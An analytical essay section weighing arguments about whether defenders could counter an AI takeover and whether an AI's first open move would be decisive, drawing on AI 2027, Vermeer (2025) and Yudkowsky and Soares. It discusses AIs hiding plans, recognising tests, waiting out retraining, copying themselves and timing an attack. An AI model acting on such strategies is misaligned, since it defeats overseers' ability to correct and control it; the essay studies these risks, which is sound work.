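The reassuring argument rests on four claims: defenders counter an advantage within weeks or months of its being revealed, takeover takes longer than that, defenders can still act after the first blow, and the AI can't produce surprises faster than people can counter them. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. They probably aren't independent, since an AI capable enough to make one false would be more likely to make the others false too. But a takeover attempt could still fail even if one of the claims were false.

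#### Defenders answer within weeks or months

The historical record over-represents surprise advantages that defenders managed to counter, and those defenders were about as intelligent as the attackers. An AI might use methods that people would take much longer to understand.

But people can often take crude measures before they understand an attack. On 11 September 2001, American authorities cleared civilian aircraft from the sky within about three and a half hours of the first crash. Disconnecting a network is a similar measure. Such measures are expensive and hard to keep up, so they give people time to develop a proper countermeasure but can't replace one. People can probably take them against most attacks, but are much less likely to be able to when an attack comes through systems they can't do without.

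#### Takeover takes longer than that

Sceptics argue that takeover stories ignore practical obstacles. An aircraft carrier takes about ten years to build, and a chip factory takes years and billions of dollars. New technology needs experiments, materials and skilled workers as well as good ideas. An AI that hired people in secret would depend on their loyalty, and governments could freeze its money.

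Results such as the attack on HAWK have weakened one part of this case by showing how quickly AI can make some discoveries, but the obstacles to building things remain. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes limits on AI research, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories.

A better objection is that only the work that people would resist has to fit inside the window. Agent-5 builds its factories with government permission, in special zones where officials have waived the usual rules. It also starts by converting existing factories, as countries did in the Second World War. The practical obstacles are therefore strong evidence against a quick takeover by an AI working in secret, but much weaker evidence against a takeover by an AI that spends years working with people's approval.

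#### Defenders survive the first blow able to act

France survived the first ten days of the German attack in 1940 but had lost the forces it needed to recover. An AI could time its attack so that every country suffered a similar loss, and it might target communications and leadership rather than try to kill as many people as possible.

Humanity is much harder to disable than France was, because it has many governments and armies and a great deal of equipment that doesn't depend on a network. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure against a future superintelligence. If this protection worked, it would also help against governments or companies that tried to take over using an obedient AI. Survival alone wouldn't be enough against the robot army in AI 2027, so the claim that humanity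 is harder to disable is most convincing before machines can run an economy without people.

#### The AI can't produce surprises faster than people answer them

Drone makers in Ukraine keep an advantage for years by replacing each version as the enemy counters it, and an AI might do this much faster. But people wouldn't have to answer every surprise if they could shut down the computers producing them, an option an army doesn't have against the enemy's engineers.

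That reply works best while the AI is running in a few known data centres. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways the United States might respond quickly and alone if an AI had spread around the world: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions high above the earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one.

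None of these looks reliable. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong electromagnetic pulses would take about 150 nuclear explosions. Ordinary buildings would protect many of the computers inside, and the damage to power grids might hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack. The internet has too many redundant connections to shut down completely, and the AI hunters could themselves get out of control. Vermeer concludes that preventing such a situation matters most, so this reassuring claim depends heavily on people acting before the AI spreads.

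### The case that the first open move would be decisive

The alarming argument also includes four claims: an AI that wanted control would wait until it expected to win, people wouldn't discover its plans and stop it, its first open move would then succeed, and people couldn't have predicted its behavior from tests on earlier AIs.

#### The AI would wait until it expected to win

An AI that expects retraining or replacement may have to act before it is ready, and if takeover is difficult, it may prefer to cooperate. But early, clumsy attempts would help people only if people responded well to them. If developers trained each model until the visible misbehaviour stopped, they might remove the model's impatience but leave its desire for control. The next AI would then be more likely to wait. Agent-4 becomes more cautious in this way after the committee's vote, and designing its own successor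 removes much of the pressure to hurry.

#### People wouldn't discover its plans and stop it

Hiding would be hard for an AI whose developers could inspect it, test it repeatedly and set traps for it. Other AIs could also report it. Davidson argues that an AI plotting with others might do better by informing on them, since people can offer deals that courts will enforce. Lukas Finnveden, in the same discussion, doubts that people would offer AIs a large enough share of future resources, and thinks people might be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth.

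In AI 2027, people find good evidence of the plot but fail to act on it. An AI may therefore succeed without perfect secrecy if it can keep the evidence ambiguous while its owners have strong reasons to continue. This makes the alarming argument more plausible, but people could improve their chances by agreeing in advance what evidence would make them stop.

#### Its first open move would succeed

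An AI couldn't rehearse an attack on the whole world, so parts of its plan might go wrong. Kokotajlo himself expects a real takeover to be messier than the story, perhaps more like a war than a single attack.

He still thinks people would probably lose that war if the AI already had the trust of its company and the American government. Consensus-1 doesn't need its plan to work perfectly, because it already controls most of the world's robots and weapons. The claim is therefore more convincing for an AI that has spent years gaining legitimate control than for one that breaks out of a data centre and attacks the next day.

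#### Earlier tests wouldn't have told people how it would behave

In "A Closer Look at Before and After," an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that researchers can test an AI and survive their mistakes before it is able to overpower people, but that a mistake after that point could kill everyone. The later AI would also know that it had a realistic chance of taking over, which the AI they could safely test knew it lacked.

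They compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by letting him pretend to run a town. He knows the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour shows little about what he would do with a real army.

Researchers could try to trick an AI into thinking it had a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for a fake weapon is different from one that can build a real weapon and understand it in detail. Researchers might instead learn to read an AI's thoughts and predict what it would do. But its thinking may change as it becomes more capable, and nobody could have tested their theory of that change beforehand. Having several superintelligent AIs police each other would raise the same problem, because it also has to work the first time people depend on it.

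The change may be less sudden than this suggests. Before an AI could take over the world, it would probably have real opportunities to steal computing time, copy itself to another company's servers or deceive a customer. Researchers could learn from how it handled those opportunities. An AI that behaved well thousands of times when it could have gained something by cheating would deserve more trust than Bob, whose power was only pretend.

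Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that an AI waiting for a decisive chance would turn down all the smaller ones. That is possible, but the AI would have to recognise every test and be patient from an early stage, when it is still fairly weak and its developers are still changing its goals. Good behaviour in small matters is therefore some evidence of safety, but this evidence weakens as the AI gets better at telling which opportunities matter.

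The AI would also find it hard to succeed the first time. It would have studied people in great detail but never seen how they respond to a real takeover attempt, so its predictions might be wrong, just as its developers' were. If the attempt failed, the AI could lose everything, while people might still have other chances. A cautious AI therefore has a strong reason to avoid an open attack until it has so much control that even a badly mistaken plan would succeed.
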